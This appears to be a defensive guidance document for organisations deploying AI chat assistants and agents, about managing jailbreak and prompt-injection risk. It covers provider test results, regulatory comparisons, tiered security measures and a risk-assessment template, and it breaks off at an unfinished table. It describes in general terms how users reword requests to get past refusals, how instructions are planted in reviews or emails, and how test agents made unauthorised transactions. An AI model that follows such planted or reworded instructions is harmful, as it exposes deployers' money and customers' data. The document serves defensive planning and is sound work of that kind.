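# Guidance for organisations that deploy AI on managing jailbreak risk: baseline measures, risk templates and training by role

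## What a jailbreak is and which part of the risk falls to the deployer

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, with which a user gets an AI system to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Most of these systems run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions, write, and carry out tasks with other software. Providers, the companies that develop these models and offer them to others, train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with building weapons or breaking into computers. Users were getting round those refusals soon after ChatGPT launched in 2022, and they still do, though it now takes far more work with the best-defended models.

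Most organisations that use AI, such as banks, hospitals and retailers, don't develop the model themselves. They are deployers, which means they use a provider's model in their own work or services. A deployer decides what the system is for, who may use it, and which databases and payment systems it can reach, but it has almost no say in how the provider trained the model. Responsibility for jailbreak risk is split in roughly the same way, and a deployer that assumes the provider has dealt with all of it will leave gaps that nobody else is in a position to close.

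### Jailbreaks and what people confuse them with

An imaginary online retailer of kitchen goods has an assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and issues refunds within set limits. The assistant runs on a provider's model that avoids obscene language. A customer asks for a filthy limerick about a toaster. The assistant declines at first, but writes it after the customer rewords the request a few times. This is a jailbreak, even though nobody is hurt, because a user found an input that got past a safeguard. Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, uses the word in much the same sense, to mean unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards.

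Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking. It means instructions, planted in material the system reads or typed by a user, that override the deployer's. If a line in a product review leads the assistant to disclose someone's address, the customer in the chat may have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports separate tests for jailbreaks, for "direct" injection, where a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and for "indirect" injection, where the hostile text is in third-party content. Jailbreaking and direct injection overlap when the deployer's instruction is itself the safeguard, so a customer who talks the assistant out of the refund rules has done both. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in joint guidance with agencies from ten other countries, treats a jailbreak as one possible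 result of a prompt injection. Whichever terms a deployer uses, it needs to know where the hostile text entered the system, because banning abusive customers does not stop instructions planted in a review.

Ordinary model error involves no attacker. The Australian guidance cites a 2023 legal brief in which a New York judge found at least six court cases that did not exist; the lawyer had relied on ChatGPT. Systems that can take actions also make mistakes in what they do. OpenAI gave Astra office tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. With the default confirmation rules switched on, it recorded unintended outcomes at a rate of 3.0%. The rate for unauthorised transactions was 4.3%. OpenAI designed these tasks to be hard, so the rates in normal use should be lower. An improper refund in the retailer's books could come from a jailbreak, an injection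 or a plain mistake, and the retailer can tell which only by checking the record of the conversation.

Some misuse does not require a jailbreak. A fraudster can ask the retailer's assistant for a courteous message about a delayed parcel, which is the kind of task the assistant is meant to do, and send it to victims. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into something harmful. Better resistance to jailbreaks does not prevent such misuse, because the model has no reason to refuse the individual requests.

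Jailbreaks also differ in reach. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, defines a jailbreak as universal if the same added text draws prohibited answers to many different requests, even in unrelated fields. A narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Davies sets a stricter test, under which a universal jailbreak must carry a user through a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. A single toxic answer is not enough. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques.

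Deployers need to pay different kinds of attention to universal jailbreaks and to those specific to their own service. Someone else will probably find a universal jailbreak of the underlying model first, and it may then work on every service built on that model unless another layer of protection stops it. A trick that works only on a retailer's refund rules is of no interest to the wider research community, so if the retailer does not look for it, a customer will be the first to find it.

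### The layers of a deployed system

A request to the retailer's assistant passes through several layers, and different people control them. The table shows who usually controls each layer when the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the provider's computers and the deployer reaches it over the internet.

| Layer | Who can change it | Who can see it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | The provider; the deployer can only pick another model | The provider, through tests and reports; the deployer, in its own transcripts |
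| Provider's classifiers | The provider | The provider; the deployer sees wrongful blocks, and misses only if it reads transcripts |
| Deployer's instructions | The deployer | The deployer, which alone knows what it intended |
| Deployer's filters | The deployer | The deployer |
| Connected tools and data | The deployer, with the suppliers of those tools | The deployer, in refund records, database logs and the like |
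| User accounts | The deployer for its customers; the provider for the deployer's own account | The deployer; the provider only if it can tell users apart |
| Staff | The deployer | Managers, colleagues, and sometimes customers |

Training gives a model a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests but does not guarantee that it will. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap somewhat overstates the improvement, because OpenAI generated the test prompts by attacking its older models. A deployer cannot retrain a hosted model, but it chooses which one to buy, and that choice affects its jailbreak risk. On jailbreak attempts involving moderate violence, with all other safeguards off, OpenAI measured refusal rates of 94.7% for Astra and 77.0% for GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and most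 cost-efficient model in the same family. Customer service assistants tend to run on cheaper models like Luna.

Classifiers are smaller automated systems that judge whether an input or output is harmful and can block it. OpenAI runs a fast one that checks whether a conversation touches a sensitive subject and passes anything it flags to a slower model, which decides whether to block the answer. In higher-risk uses, a further classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through. Classifiers are separate from the model, so they keep running when a jailbreak gets past the model's refusals, as Anthropic has said of its own safeguards, according to SecurityWeek. They can also account for most of the difference between two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that both products use the same trained weights (the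 numbers that make up a model). Fable 5 has extra classifiers and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and is available only to vetted partners.

These classifiers cover only specific risks. OpenAI's two-stage system covers biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity. The new classifiers on Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building rival frontier models. A rude poem or a refund to someone who never bought anything will not trigger them.

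The deployer is responsible for the remaining layers. Its instructions, which the model receives as text with each conversation, set out the job and its limits. Recent models follow such instructions well; in OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override them. But an instruction never to refund more than a certain sum works only as long as the model follows it, whereas a cap in the payment software holds whatever the model does. The deployer's own filters can look for things the provider has no reason to check, such as another customer's address in an answer. The connected tools and data determine how much damage a successful attack can do. An assistant that can only read a public catalogue may say something embarrassing, but if it can issue refunds, the deployer can lose money.

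User accounts are the one layer that both sides share. A provider sees the deployer as a single customer, so one abusive shopper can make the whole retailer look abusive. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier for each end user to their traffic, so it can act against an abusive user without affecting the rest of the service, but the deployer has to choose to send it. Staff come last in the table, but they set up every layer the deployer controls, use the system themselves and read the complaints.

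Providers do not automatically tell deployers what they see. OpenAI offers enterprise customers automatic alerts for Astra, but these cover cases where the model may be overstepping its user's instructions, not cases where a user oversteps the deployer's. Monitoring also depends on which interface a business uses to reach the model. Chat Completions does not have this monitoring for Astra, and on another interface the system can monitor some requests but cannot link them into a single conversation or pause it. When OpenAI stops a conversation, its privacy commitments mean it cannot always explain why in detail.

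### Running an open-weight model instead

Some providers publish their model's weights so that anyone can download and run them. A deployer that runs a downloaded model becomes responsible for the top two rows of the table. It can retrain the model and see everything the model does, without sending data outside the organisation. But the download does not include the classifiers a provider runs on its own servers, no outside team watches for abuse, and a fix takes effect only when the deployer installs it. With a hosted model, the provider can fix a jailbreak for every customer at once, or withdraw the model from all of them, as Anthropic did for a time with Fable 5 in June 2026.

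Davies, who works at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones at the end of 2025. Providers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that there is less for a jailbreak to unlock. In October 2026, UK AISI found this effective for open-weight protein models, but the protection may not last if someone trains the model further. The retailer, whose main worries are refunds and addresses, can still use an open-weight model, but it has to supply or buy the classifiers that a hosted service would have included.

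### Why no provider promises full resistance

A model learns from examples roughly when to refuse, rather than checking requests against a list of forbidden sentences. It then applies what it learned to requests nobody has written before. More and better examples make it more accurate, but as CNAS explains, no model generalises perfectly, so there will always be some inputs it misjudges. Providers acknowledge this. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models" and says it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort. Anthropic judged that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

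Tightening the boundary also blocks more harmless requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider could tighten the boundary further, but it would lose more legitimate customers, so at some point it stops.

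The best public measure of providers' progress against jailbreaks is how long a skilled team needs to find one. CNAS reports that in April 2026 UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Citing Anthropic's documentation, CNAS also reports that the institute jailbroke Fable 5 in single-question conversations within hours, and within days extended the jailbreak to long tasks in which the model works through many steps with tools. The extension is more serious because long tasks are where a capable model can do real damage. OpenAI said at the release of GPT-5.6 that it had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised AI chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of the model. According to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's findings, UK AISI still found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before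 launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

Results from September 2026 look better, but they come from different testers. Four private firms attacked Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require a jailbreak to unlock prohibited behaviour and leave the model still working well. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and OpenAI then added mitigations for them. Its account of the testing includes no jailbreak round by UK AISI, so it gives no figure to compare with the six hours for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, though less severe ones may exist. Earlier in the year, about 1,700 hours of attacks on a new Anthropic classifier design produced no universal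 jailbreak, but some narrow ones succeeded.

Deployers should interpret the testing times with care, because the testers may have had access that outsiders lack. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with guardrails removed, and a view of the safety monitor's reasoning. If the later tests ran on similar terms, an outsider would need longer than six hours. But only the person who discovers a jailbreak has to spend that time, since anyone who obtains the finished jailbreak can simply use it.

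The figures in hours also come from the subjects that providers defend most heavily. Davies reported that a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other harmful content took ten minutes. For a retailer worried about abuse or obscenity under its own logo, the ten-minute figure is more relevant, even allowing for a year of progress since. The retailer also can't rely on buying a more capable model, because Davies found that capability scores had very little to do with resistance to jailbreaks (an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Engineering effort aimed at the problem did improve resistance.

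### What the deployer stands to lose

The mildest harm is usually content that appears under the deployer's name. For example, a customer gets a retailer's assistant to write something abusive or dangerous and posts a screenshot. Readers see the retailer's logo and don't know which provider's model produced the words. The severity depends on the audience. The toaster limerick is a joke at a kitchen shop but a serious failure in a homework helper for children.

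Loss of data or money comes through connected tools, where prompt injection is at least as important as jailbreaking because the hostile text can arrive in an email or a web page without any hostile user. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried 1,810 known injection attacks on Astra, aimed at outcomes such as data theft and unauthorised payments. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a given goal would succeed, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of injections. At that rate, the probability that at least one of a thousand independent attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 88%. Real attempts are not independent, and few of the retailer's customers attack as well as OpenAI's automated tester, so the 88% is not a forecast, but it does give the retailer a reason to care about how much damage a single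 success could do.

The remaining harm falls on other people, when someone uses the deployer's service to get help with fraud, hacking or worse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to plan attacks and work on explosives, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. They do not say whether any of this happened through a deployer's product, but a public assistant that requires no login would give such people access to a strong model without an account in their own name. Deployers with special permissions have more to protect. OpenAI gives verified security and biology organisations access to riskier capabilities, and lists compromised accounts among those trusted users as a separate threat. If the provider traces abuse to a deployer's account, it may restrict or suspend that account, and every legitimate user then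 loses the service.

Of these harms, safety documents written for providers cover harm to third parties in the most depth, and they focus there on catastrophe. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's scenarios for Astra are self-spreading attacks on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and intrusions into the financial system that cost billions. OpenAI gives priority to attacks that work broadly, and still considers narrower ones when they enable a step towards severe harm. That order is sensible for a company with a very large number of users, but it puts a trick that works only on one retailer's refund rules near the bottom of the provider's list, if it is there at all. The provider does not know the refund rules, or that the assistant can see home addresses.

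Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that provider policies concentrate on prevention, through tests and conditions for release, and neglect the capacity to coordinate a response when prevention fails. Mengesha has large-scale crises in mind, but the retailer would face the same gap on a small scale if it found a working jailbreak in its own transcripts and wanted the provider to fix the model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading providers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026, and those routes covered particular subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they had.

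## What existing guidance asks of deployers

Several governments and standards bodies have published guidance on securing AI systems, and much of it applies to deployers as well as providers. The guidance covers a wide range of attacks, from stealing models to corrupting training data, so a deployer worried about jailbreaks has to pick out the relevant parts. It includes most of the measures that limit the damage from a jailbreak, but much less on how to notice one or how much resistance is enough.

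### The main documents

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out thirteen principles, on subjects ranging from staff training to the disposal of old models. It uses "Developers" for providers and "System Operators" for deployers. The Code is voluntary, but its provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard adopted that December, has almost identical provisions, so a deployer that follows one will already meet nearly all of the other.

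Under the Code, an organisation can be both a Developer and a System Operator, because anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system is a Developer. A retailer that builds its own assistant on a provider's model has arguably created a system, and would then have to keep an audit trail of the assistant's built-in prompts, while a retailer that buys a finished chatbot would not. ETSI points out that a system operator can also count as a provider under EU law if it changes the system.

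Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, shows how four kinds of organisation could meet the Code. One kind builds a chatbot on a provider's model, such as a small shop whose chatbot recommends products and tracks orders. The Code itself does not use the word "jailbreak". The guide lists "model jailbreaking" as a training topic for engineers at companies that build language models, while the matching advice for chatbot builders concerns prompt injection.

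In the United States, NIST (2026), the government agency that writes technical standards and guidance, is developing control overlays for AI. Each overlay adapts a standard catalogue of security controls to one kind of system or use. NIST plans separate volumes for generative AI, which includes chat assistants, and for agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The outline it published in January 2026 covers predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies things, such as which machine will break down or which job applicant will do well. In late October, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no draft for generative AI. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to write that in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027.

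### What EU law adds, and when

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for deployers apply only to high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it runs, keep its logs and report serious incidents. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. An assistant that answers questions about saucepans is in none of these fields, but a system the retailer used to choose between job applicants would probably fall under employment.

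These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. One reason was that the technical standards that providers need were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and published the first such standard in October 2026. The rules will apply to a system already in service when they start only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

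Whatever the level of risk, the Act requires deployers to support the AI literacy of their staff. Since 2 December 2026, it has also banned them from using AI to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. This ban is the part of the Act that comes closest to addressing jailbreaks. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such material must have reasonable safeguards, and under the European Union's explanatory text, whether they are reasonable depends partly on whether they withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such material. A retailer would therefore not break it merely because a customer jailbroke its assistant, but if the retailer counts as the assistant's provider, it must also have reasonable safeguards.

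### The documents compared

The table covers only the duties of deployers. "Required" in the UK and ETSI column means required of an organisation that has chosen to follow the document. Every NIST entry is at most a recommendation, because NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them.

| Measure | UK Code and ETSI standard | NIST outline for predictive AI | EU AI Act, Article 26 (high-risk systems) |
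|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Required: "shall analyse threats and manage security risks" | Recommended | Absent, apart from data protection assessments under other law |
| Filtering | Required for inputs ("checks and sanitisation"); absent for outputs | Recommended for inputs and outputs | Absent |
| Access limits | Required: permissions "only provided as required for functionality" | Recommended | Absent |
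| Logging | Required; analysing the logs is only recommended | Recommended, including review | Required |
| Testing | Required before deployment; independent testers recommended | Recommended | Absent |
| Training | Required, and "tailored to the specific roles" | Absent | Required for the people who oversee the system |
| Incident plan | Required: "create, test and maintain" | Absent | Absent, but the deployer must report serious incidents |
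| Supplier information | Required: a "due diligence assessment" of the provider | Recommended: the origin of components | Required: follow the provider's instructions |

"Absent" means something different in each column. NIST assumes in its outline that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and the standard controls for a system of moderate importance, so training and incident plans may be missing only because NIST expects them to exist. The list of controls is also unfinished. Article 26 has gaps partly because the Act's cybersecurity requirements apply to the high-risk system itself, and the provider is mainly responsible for meeting them.

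The difference between "shall" and "should" in the UK Code matters for jailbreaks. A deployer "shall log" what the system and its users do, but only "should analyse" the logs. The retailer could meet the requirement by recording every conversation without reading any. In an ordinary break-in, a failed login or a crashed server might still raise the alarm. A jailbreak often leaves no sign except the text of the conversation, so unread logs are useful only after someone complains.

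The filtering provision uses "shall", but its scope is limited. It covers checks "when designing the model", which fits a provider better than a deployer using a hosted model, and it does not cover the system's answers. The Code includes limits on how fast someone can send requests only as an example of how a Developer might protect a model it offers to other businesses. It has no explicit equivalent for a shop with a public chat window, although attackers who can try hundreds of rewordings are more likely to find one that works.

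If a provider knows of a threat it cannot resolve, the Code requires it to tell deployers, who must then tell their users. Jailbreaks are such a threat for every provider, so on a literal reading every provider must tell its customers how exposed its model is. The Code also recommends giving users "detailed descriptions of the risks", but a sufficiently detailed description of a jailbreak tells readers how to repeat it. Staff and customers need to know what could happen and what to do about it, but not how to carry out the jailbreak.

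### How an overlay adapts a control

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, contains general controls for all kinds of computer systems. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes how an overlay adapts them to a particular technology. The people writing the overlay select controls from the catalogue, modify them where the technology brings unusual risks, add guidance for those implementing them, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to run a scan.

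The least privilege control, AC-06, illustrates these steps. It limits each person or program to the access its task requires. In the predictive AI outline, NIST first records that AC-06 is already among the standard controls for a system of moderate importance and applies throughout the system's life. It then states its assumption that the organisation may manage access to the AI system through the same accounts and permissions as everything else. The added guidance extends the control from people to software, including AI agents, and suggests giving each service its own identity instead of a shared one. Finally, the entry lists the attacks that the control helps against, by their numbers in NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI.

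The same steps work for the retailer's chat assistant, though NIST has not yet published its own version for generative AI. The retailer probably applies least privilege to its staff already, so it would select that control and keep the wording. The new guidance would say that the assistant has its own account on the order system, separate from the customer service team's. That account can read only the orders of the customer who is logged in. It can issue a refund up to the retailer's limit but cannot change where the money goes. When the retailer gives the assistant a new tool, someone reviews the permissions again. The list of attacks would include jailbreaks and prompt injection. These limits don't make a jailbreak less likely to work, but they prevent a customer who succeeds from using the assistant to open someone else's order.

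Other controls are harder to adapt. To detect unauthorised commands, NIST's outline suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as existing software detects attacks on databases. This works when the hostile text has a recognisable form, but a customer trying to get round the refund rules writes ordinary sentences that someone with a real complaint might also write. An overlay for chat assistants would have to replace this advice with a check based on meaning, and allow for that check sometimes being wrong.

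### A baseline and three tiers

Only logging and, in different senses, information from the supplier appear in all three columns of the table. That is too little for a baseline, and the overlap is small partly because Article 26 is narrow in scope and NIST assumes that other controls already exist. The UK and ETSI provisions are a better starting point because they apply to deployers in any sector. The other documents support most of these provisions.

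These documents draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ETSI built its standard on the UK Code. The Code cites NIST and the Australian Signals Directorate, and Sotiropoulos lists Singapore's guidelines on securing AI systems among the supporting references. Neither the Code nor the ETSI standard reports a trial in which deployers that took these measures suffered fewer jailbreaks. The case for the baseline is that each measure blocks an obvious way for things to go wrong, and most of them cost little.

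Applied to jailbreaks, the shared measures come to this:

1. Assess the risk in writing before launch, naming jailbreaks and prompt injection, and revisit the assessment when the model, instructions or tools change.
2. Find out which risks the provider's safeguards cover.
3. Give the system only the data and tools that its job requires.
4. Keep the provider's filters switched on.
5. Record conversations and actions, and name someone to read a sample.
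6. Test the system against the deployer's own rules before launch and after a change of model.
7. Train people for the part they play.
8. Write down who can switch the system off and who contacts the provider.

The fifth measure goes further than the Code's "shall" provisions to address the problem of unread logs. Organisations can extend the rest of the baseline in the same way, turning more of the Code's recommendations into requirements as the stakes rise. Sotiropoulos already scales "regularly" by risk, from continuous or weekly checks for high risk to quarterly or annual checks for low risk.

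An internal assistant without tools needs only the lightest form of the baseline measures. Suppose the retailer's staff use one to draft product descriptions. The users are employees with named accounts, hostile text gets in only if someone pastes it, and the assistant can only answer. A one-page assessment, an afternoon of testing and a quarterly log review would be reasonable. The most likely failures are an offensive draft or a misleading answer, and a person sees both before anything reaches a customer.

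Strangers can attack a public chatbot as often as they like, and its answers appear under the retailer's name. At this tier the deployer should add its own output check, limit how many messages each user can send, and send the provider an identifier for each user where the provider accepts one. It should also review logs weekly or automate the review. The Code recommends telling users which uses are prohibited, and a public service has no good reason not to. The Code also requires deployers to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. For a chatbot, the policy should state that jailbreaks count, since several leading providers exclude them from theirs.

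An agent that can act needs limits outside the model, such as the refund cap in the payment software, and a person should approve anything large or hard to undo. If a deployer relies on this approval, the Code requires technical measures to support it. In practice the approver needs to see the conversation, because a request to approve a refund looks the same whether or not the customer tricked the assistant into making it. The Code recommends using independent testers and being able to restore "a known good state", and both should be required at this tier. Testing also has to include hostile text in reviews, emails and anything else the agent reads.

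The retailer's assistant belongs in this last tier because it issues refunds, even though it looks like a chatbot to customers. A deployer should choose the tier by what the system can do. However, a system in a higher tier does not always need every measure from the lower tiers. For example, an agent that only employees can reach needs the limits on its tools but does not need measures meant for anonymous strangers, such as a public reporting policy.

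### What a small firm can do

A small firm that buys a finished chatbot often cannot add a filter, retest the underlying model or see everything the product records. It still counts as a System Operator under the UK Code. The seller often does too, because the term also covers companies that contract to deploy an AI system for others. The two can therefore divide the work, and the small firm's main chance to influence who does what is before it signs the contract.

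It can put a few questions to the seller at that point:

- Which kinds of misuse do the product's safeguards cover, and who tested them?
- Can the firm read and export its own conversations?
- Will the seller give notice before it changes the underlying model?
- Whom does the firm contact about a jailbreak, and how quickly do they respond?
- Which connections to orders, payments and customer records can the firm turn off?

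The Code supports some of these questions. Sellers in the Developer role should share their test findings, and a deployer that picks a poorly documented product must be able to justify the choice in writing. A small customer cannot force a large supplier to answer, but it can compare two suppliers and take a refusal into account.

After that, the most useful step is to turn off every connection the firm does not need, which takes minutes and requires no knowledge of AI. Someone who knows the business can spend an hour trying to make the chatbot break its rules, then save the results to compare after the next update. Sotiropoulos suggests that smaller organisations keep up with new threats simply by noting major developments and discussing them in knowledge-sharing sessions. The guide also raises the prior question of whether a simple task needs a large language model at all. For example,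 customers can track a parcel on an ordinary web page, which has no model to jailbreak.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized firms have policies on keeping logs but often lack proof that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A small firm can check for the same problem by asking one employee to find its AI system's conversations from a particular day. If nobody can find them, the firm may not have the records it needs to investigate an incident.

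### Whether general security guidance is enough

Many security professionals would say that deployers don't need separate guidance on jailbreaks because a jailbreak is one kind of attack among many. The UK Code already requires systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", and limited permissions, logs and incident plans help whatever the attack is. More documents would also add work, especially for small firms that have not yet followed the existing guidance. In the consultation before the Code, 80% of respondents endorsed the UK government's plan and between 83% and 90% supported each principle. These figures show that respondents accept the principles, but not that the principles stop jailbreaks.

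The objection is largely right about limiting damage. A good security team would already want most of the agent tier's measures for any software that moves money, so writing them again from scratch would be wasteful.

The Code is less convincing about what counts as a threat. Its examples for threat modelling are data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and model inversion and membership inference, which extract information about that data. A deployer with a hosted model can do little about any of them. The retailer could work through all three and finish its threat model without considering a customer who persuades the assistant to ignore the refund rules. The Code's introduction does mention prompt injection, and the joint guidance from Australia and its partners mentions jailbreaks by name. A careful reader would therefore know to consider such attacks, but guidance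 for thousands of organisations should not depend on careful reading.

A further difficulty is that misuse may not count as a security problem. Sotiropoulos writes mainly about attacks on a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and puts misuse out of scope, while noting that measures such as access control, monitoring and rate limits also help against it. If a customer gets the assistant to write abuse or explain how to commit fraud, no data has leaked and the service is still running, so a security team could reasonably conclude that it has no incident to deal with. Any screenshot the customer shared would then go to the communications team, which has no access to the logs.

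The general documents also don't set a standard for passing. A deployer must test before launch, but the Code does not specify how many attempts to make, which failures matter most or what attack success rate is tolerable. Conventional security testing can often do without these details because the flaws it finds can be repaired. No provider can repair jailbreaks completely, so a deployer will nearly always launch with some attacks still working. The UK government accepts that some risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls, and leaves each organisation to judge that risk against its own tolerance. A large bank has staff who can make that judgement, but the kitchen shop needs more help, which a short supplement to the existing codes could provide without repeating the rest.

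## The risk assessment template

The UK Code leaves each deployer to decide how much risk to accept. A written template helps with that decision because the assessor can't skip difficult questions unnoticed, and people who join later can see why colleagues launched the system. The template in the table has twelve fields, and a small firm should be able to complete it for one system in an afternoon.

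| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Purpose and users | The system's job, who can reach it, and which uses are out of bounds |
| Model and supplier | Model and version, who hosts it, what the provider's safeguards cover, whom to contact |
| What it can read and do | Every data source and tool, with the permissions on each |
| Who might attack, and why | Likely attackers, what they want, and what they know |
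| Harm scenarios | One line for each way a successful attack could hurt someone |
| Existing controls | Measures that work today, and which scenarios each one affects |
| Likelihood | Expected successes a month, as a range |
| Impact | Average loss per success, and harm to other people in words |
| Residual risk | What remains with the controls in place |
| Owner | One named person |
| Decision | Launch, change or stop, with the reasons and the date |
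| Events that reopen the assessment | New model version, new tool, reported jailbreak |

Some systems don't need the whole form. The final draft of the international standard *AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2025) suggests that an organisation can use a briefer assessment to find out whether a system needs a full one. For jailbreak risk, the first three fields are enough for this briefer assessment. If the system is an internal assistant without tools or sensitive data, the assessor can then add a paragraph on the remaining risk and stop there.

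### The system and its attackers

Purpose comes first because nobody can recognise misuse until someone has written down what the system is for. The OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, also lists "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use" first among the components of its framework for examining how banks use AI. Purpose also affects how serious an attack is. Sotiropoulos rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk in a recruitment chatbot and a low risk in one that summarises internal documents. The kitchen retailer's entry for users should read "anyone who opens the chat window", which is more accurate than "our customers".

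The model version belongs on the form because resistance to jailbreaks varies widely, even between models from the same provider. The assessor should also note which subjects the provider's safeguards cover, so that any harm scenario outside them stands out. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend that an organisation take on the risk tasks for which it has substantially better information or opportunity than others in the supply chain. They wrote mainly for model developers, but the same rule makes the refund scenarios the retailer's job.

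The third field usually affects the size of the loss most. Sotiropoulos suggests listing every connection with its permissions and asking a security specialist what harm they could do with the same access. The specialist should also consider what would happen if the system used its connections in the wrong order or for an unintended purpose. The list should also include abilities the retailer doesn't plan to use. If the retailer wants a text chat but the model also accepts images, an attacker can send an image.

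Suppose the retailer's developers connected the assistant to the order system through the customer service team's account because that was quickest. The assistant can then open any customer's record. Nobody chose to give it that access, and probably nobody would notice until they had to write down which records the assistant can open.

The attacker field can draw on a draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) published in November, which classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. The retailer's list might include customers who want refunds for goods they intend to keep, people who want a funny screenshot, thieves who want addresses in bulk, and someone looking for one particular person's address. It should also include outsiders who plant instructions in product reviews. These attackers differ in persistence and knowledge. Someone after a screenshot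 will probably give up after a few refusals, so a message limit may be enough, but a thief can come back every day. A former employee who knows the refund rules may not need many attempts.

A harm scenario specifies an attacker, something the system can do and a person who suffers from it. "Jailbreak" is too vague to assess, but someone in accounts can estimate the cost of "a customer persuades the assistant to refund a pan she has kept". Sotiropoulos's advice on assessing chatbots includes abuse and the reputational and legal risks of misleading or inappropriate content, so the retailer also needs lines for screenshots of obscene replies and for fraudsters who use the assistant to write to victims.

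The assessor then matches each existing control to the scenarios it affects. A refund cap, for example, limits the loss on a single refund but doesn't protect addresses. Planned controls don't count until they are in place. Without this matching, an assessor can easily write "provider has strong safeguards" once and feel reassured about every scenario.

### Expected monthly loss

For harms with a price, the assessor can combine likelihood and impact in one sum:

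Expected monthly loss = conversations × hostile share × success rate × average loss per success

The hostile share is the proportion of conversations in which someone tries to get round the safeguards. The success rate is the proportion of those attempts that work. The retailer has to estimate this rate by testing its own system. The average loss is calculated over all successful attempts, including those that cost nothing.

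All the figures in this example are illustrative. The retailer's assistant has 200,000 conversations a month, of which 0.05%, or 100, are hostile. If 5% of those succeed, the retailer has five successes a month. Improper refunds average €40 per success, or €200 a month. Each success also has a 1% chance of reaching other customers' records, which would cost €200,000. That adds an average of €2,000 per success, or €10,000 a month. The total expected loss is €10,200 a month.

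The retailer could improve its filters and instructions until half as many attacks succeed, which would save €5,100 a month. Or it could give the assistant its own account on the order system, limited to the logged-in customer's orders. If the limit works, this would save the whole €10,000, even though just as many attacks would succeed.

The success rate is uncertain, so the retailer should repeat the sum with a low and a high value:

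| Success rate | Successes a month | Refunds | Customer records | Total | Total without access to the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
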